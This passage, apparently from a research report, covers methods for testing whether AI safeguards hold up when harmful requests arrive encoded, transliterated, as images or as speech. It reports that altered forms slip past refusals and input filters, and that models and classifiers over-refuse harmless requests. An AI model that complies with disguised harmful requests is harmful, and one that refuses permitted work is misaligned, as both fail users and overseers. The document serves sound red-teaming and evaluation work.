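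A judge that works well on plain text may do worse on answers to altered requests. In Bin Safi's study, two judge models assessed whether the model had engaged with each request. They agreed on 99.1% of answers to English requests, but on only 80.2% when digits replaced some letters. For Arabic, they agreed on 95.0% in Arabic script and 76.7% in Arabizi. If a judge makes more mistakes on one form of request, those mistakes can create a false difference between forms or hide a real one. People therefore need to check a sample of answers from each form, not just one sample of the whole.

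Some mistakes come from a judge's instructions. Zhang and colleagues told their judge to count an answer that only repeats the request as a refusal. It marked all 1,500 bare copies of encoded text they gave it as refusals, so a model that only repeated its input would have appeared perfectly safe. Searches for stock phrases can overcount or undercount refusals. In Jordan's tests, such a search put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while judges reading the answers put it at 20.9%, because the model often began with a refusal and then answered. For Opus 5, the search found 7.0% and the judges 11.5%.

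### Grading the harm

Judges also have to decide how much help counts as harmful. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a platform for testing models across text, images, audio and video, uses five labels: full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and no usable response. Its strict rate of harmful answers counts only full compliance, while its lenient rate also counts partial compliance. For direct typed requests, the strict rate averaged 3.1% across six models and the lenient rate averaged 4.4%.

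The boundary between full and partial compliance is hard to judge. On a sample from longer conversations, a human annotator agreed with only 58% of the judge's full-compliance labels, though the judge identified 94% of the answers that people had put in that category. Two people also agreed only moderately about this boundary. The lenient rate is less sensitive to the problem because it doesn't change when an answer moves between full and partial compliance. Reporting both rates shows how much a result depends on where the judge sets the boundary.

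Graded labels also keep testers from counting every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. In *MUSE*, GPT-4o refused 71% of harmful requests written inside images, but none of its other valid answers fully complied. In Bin Safi's study, 116 of the 548 on-topic answers contained usable harmful content, so counting all 548 as harmful would have overstated the harm nearly fivefold.

### Scoring only understood requests

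Aloufi and colleagues formalise the idea of judging safety only where a model has understood the request. For a request x and an answer y, C(x, y) is 1 if the answer shows understanding and 0 if it doesn't. A judge then assigns one of four labels:

- R0: a refusal
- R1: a harmless answer
- R2: risky content with warnings
- R3: direct harmful help

The rate of harmful compliance among understood inputs is

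(number of answers with C = 1 and label R2 or R3) / (number of answers with C = 1).

This is an estimate of h in the earlier formula, whereas the rate over all requests is an estimate of u · h.

Aloufi and colleagues also define cross-modal safety inconsistency, the measure behind the relative declines of 22% and 31% reported earlier for speech. They describe it in words, as the relative fall in safety from text to audio, without giving a formula. The most natural reading is

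inconsistency = (S(text) − S(audio)) / S(text),

where S is the share of requests that the model handles safely. A fall from 90% to 63% gives a score of 30%, but so does a fall from 30% to 21%, so the score should appear beside the two rates. The comparison can also mislead if the model understood different requests in each form. To avoid this, a tester can calculate both rates on the requests that the model understood in both forms.

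### A worked example

In this invented example, a tester sends a model 200 harmful requests, each once in plain text and once in an encoding. The model understands all the plain versions. It gives harmful answers to ten requests in each form, so both rates are 5% and the safeguards seem to work equally well.

A separate check then shows that the model did not understand 140 of the encoded requests. All ten harmful answers to encoded requests came from the other 60, a rate of 16.7%. In plain text, only three of the same 60 requests received harmful answers, a rate of 5%. The table matches the encoded and plain-text results for these 60 requests.

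| | Harmful when encoded | Not harmful when encoded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful in plain text | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Not harmful in plain text | 8 | 49 | 57 |
| Total | 10 | 50 | 60 |

The exact McNemar test measures how easily chance could produce this difference. It leaves out the 51 requests with the same result in both forms, because they don't favour either form. Of the remaining nine, eight failed only when encoded and one failed only in plain text. If the form made no difference, each of the nine would be as likely to fail only in plain text as only when encoded.

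There are 2⁹ = 512 equally likely sequences of nine tosses. Nine of them contain exactly eight heads and one contains nine heads, so the chance of eight or more heads is 10/512. An equally uneven split in the other direction would also count as a difference, so the test doubles this:

p = 2 × (9 + 1) / 512 = 0.039.

A split at least this uneven would therefore occur about 4% of the time if the form made no difference. This does not mean there is a 4% chance that the safeguards are equally good.

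The result changes when the test covers all 200 requests. Eight requests get a harmful answer only when encoded and eight only in plain text, so p is 1. Seven of the eight plain-text cases are requests that the model did not understand when encoded. These seven cancel out the net increase in harmful answers among the requests that it did understand.

The number of changed results matters more than the number of requests. Five changes in the same direction give p = 2/32, or about 0.06, so at least six are needed to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. Tülu 3's refusals of altered harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, with five results changing, all in the same direction.

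The result would also be weaker evidence if the study had tested ten encodings. With ten independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 can be as high as 40%. Wang and colleagues therefore corrected for the number of comparisons in *MUSE*.

### Are the understood requests typical?

The test compares each of the 60 requests with its own plain-text version, so differences between easy and hard requests can't explain the result. But the 60 may not be typical of the full 200. The model might decode short requests with common words more easily, and its safeguards might work differently on longer ones. In the example, when the requests were in plain text, the model gave harmful answers to 5% of the 60 it had understood and 5% of the other 140. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to the unusual versions of those 140 if it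 could decode them.

Selecting answers that show understanding creates a further problem, because those answers were produced during the experiment. If the safeguards affect whether an answer appears to show understanding, then selecting on understanding also partly selects on safety. Jordan faced a similar problem in conversations with more than one request. The main results covered every conversation, and results limited to those in which the model had refused the first request served only as a check. Testers of input forms can likewise report the rate over all requests first.

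Short refusals create the most uncertainty. Suppose the 60 answers in the example consist of 10 harmful ones, 20 safe ones that discuss the request and 30 one-line refusals. If all the refusals count as understood, the harmful rate among understood answers is 10/60, or 16.7%. If none do, it is 10/30, or 33.3%. Aloufi and colleagues' judge counted refusals as understood, which would give the lower rate here.

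A test can credit a refusal only when the response shows that the model noticed the danger. Wang and colleagues did this in VoxSafeBench for dangers that can be detected only from the sound. The rule is harder to apply when the words themselves are harmful, because the best answer may be a brief refusal that doesn't show what the model noticed.

A separate test of understanding narrows the possible explanations, but a model can identify a request's meaning when asked and still fail to use it when answering. In Bin Safi's experiments, models refused 18.0% of the rewritten harmful requests whose meaning they had identified, and 8.1% of the rest. They did not refuse the other 82% of the requests they had identified, usually because they wrote about something else.

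Bin Safi also asked models to rewrite each request in its original script and then answer the rewritten version. Gemma-3-4B refused 34% of harmful Hindi requests written in Latin letters, 86% after rewriting them itself, and 100% when they were given in the original Hindi script. Its safeguards evidently worked once the meaning was explicit, which suggests that it misread the requests when it first answered them. With Arabizi, which the model decoded less accurately, refusals rose only from 26% to 32%.

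### Which layer refused?

A commercial product can stop a harmful request at three points. A filter can block the input, the model can write a refusal, or another filter can remove the answer. Jordan told these cases apart by reading the technical information providers return with each response, such as why generation stopped.

The distinction matters most for Claude Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 harmless requests designed to look risky. The provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of them, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The classifier therefore accounted for 73.7% of the refusals, and retraining the model to reduce over-refusal would have addressed only the smaller share.

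The proportions differ with other requests and models. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, the classifier blocked 16.3% of the requests to Opus 5 and the model refused 80.8%. No input classifier blocked any request to Claude Haiku 4.5 in Jordan's tests, so comparing the two models' total refusal rates would compare a model and its filter with a model alone.

A filter can also make a model's safeguards seem to depend on the form of the input. Suppose a text filter stops 100 of 200 harmful requests, and the model refuses 60 of the 100 that reach it. Together they stop 160 requests, or 80%. If the same requests arrive as images, which the filter can't read, the model receives all 200 and refuses 120. The model refuses 60% of what it receives in both cases, but the product as a whole now stops only 60% of the requests instead of 80%, and it needs a better filter to make up the difference.

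A tester should therefore record results for each layer as well as for the whole product. If a filter blocks a request, the tester can't see what the model would have done, so to compare the model's own behaviour they must use only requests that reached it in both forms. These may differ from the blocked ones, which is the same selection problem that arises with understanding. Developers can avoid it by switching off the filters, but outside testers usually can't.

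### Choosing which forms to test

Combinations of forms quickly become too many to test. To study fairness in speech, Aloufi and colleagues prepared 700 requests in 48 versions each, with different speakers, accents and emotions. That makes 33,600 recordings, without varying the language or background noise.

A test meant to estimate average risk should use the most common forms of input. If the goal is instead to estimate what a determined person could get from the model, it is better to use forms that the model reads well but that its safety training probably missed.

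A quick reading test on harmless text can remove unsuitable forms before the more demanding work begins. Zhang and colleagues screened seven altered forms this way, and only two were usable with more than one model. Two others were unreadable to every model. With the remaining three, most models repeated the input so often that their refusal rates were unreliable. A form that one model can't read should stay on the list, because that model's successor might be able to read it.

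A result for one alteration doesn't necessarily hold for others of the same class. Llama-3.1-8B refused harmful and harmless requests at the same rate when they were written in look-alike letters, but the rates differed by 18 points when they were written in bold mathematical letters. Both alterations replace ordinary letters with similar-looking ones, yet a tester who tried only one would have reached a different conclusion about the model depending on which they chose.

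When there are many possible combinations, software testers often cover every pair of options instead of every full combination. Four languages, four voices and four kinds of background noise make 64 combinations, but 16 well-chosen ones include every pairing of a language with a voice, a language with a noise and a voice with a noise. Testing those 16 would reveal a weakness that depends on two features, such as a particular voice in a particular language, but could miss one that depends on a specific combination of all three.

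Choosing forms at random lets a tester draw conclusions about untested forms. If a tester lists several hundred forms, draws 30 at random and finds no gap in any of them, then with 95% confidence no more than about 10% of the listed forms have a gap that the test could detect. This limit doesn't apply to forms missing from the list. If the tester adds forms because they seem likely to fail, the tester needs to report those results separately, since including them would make the sample unrepresentative.
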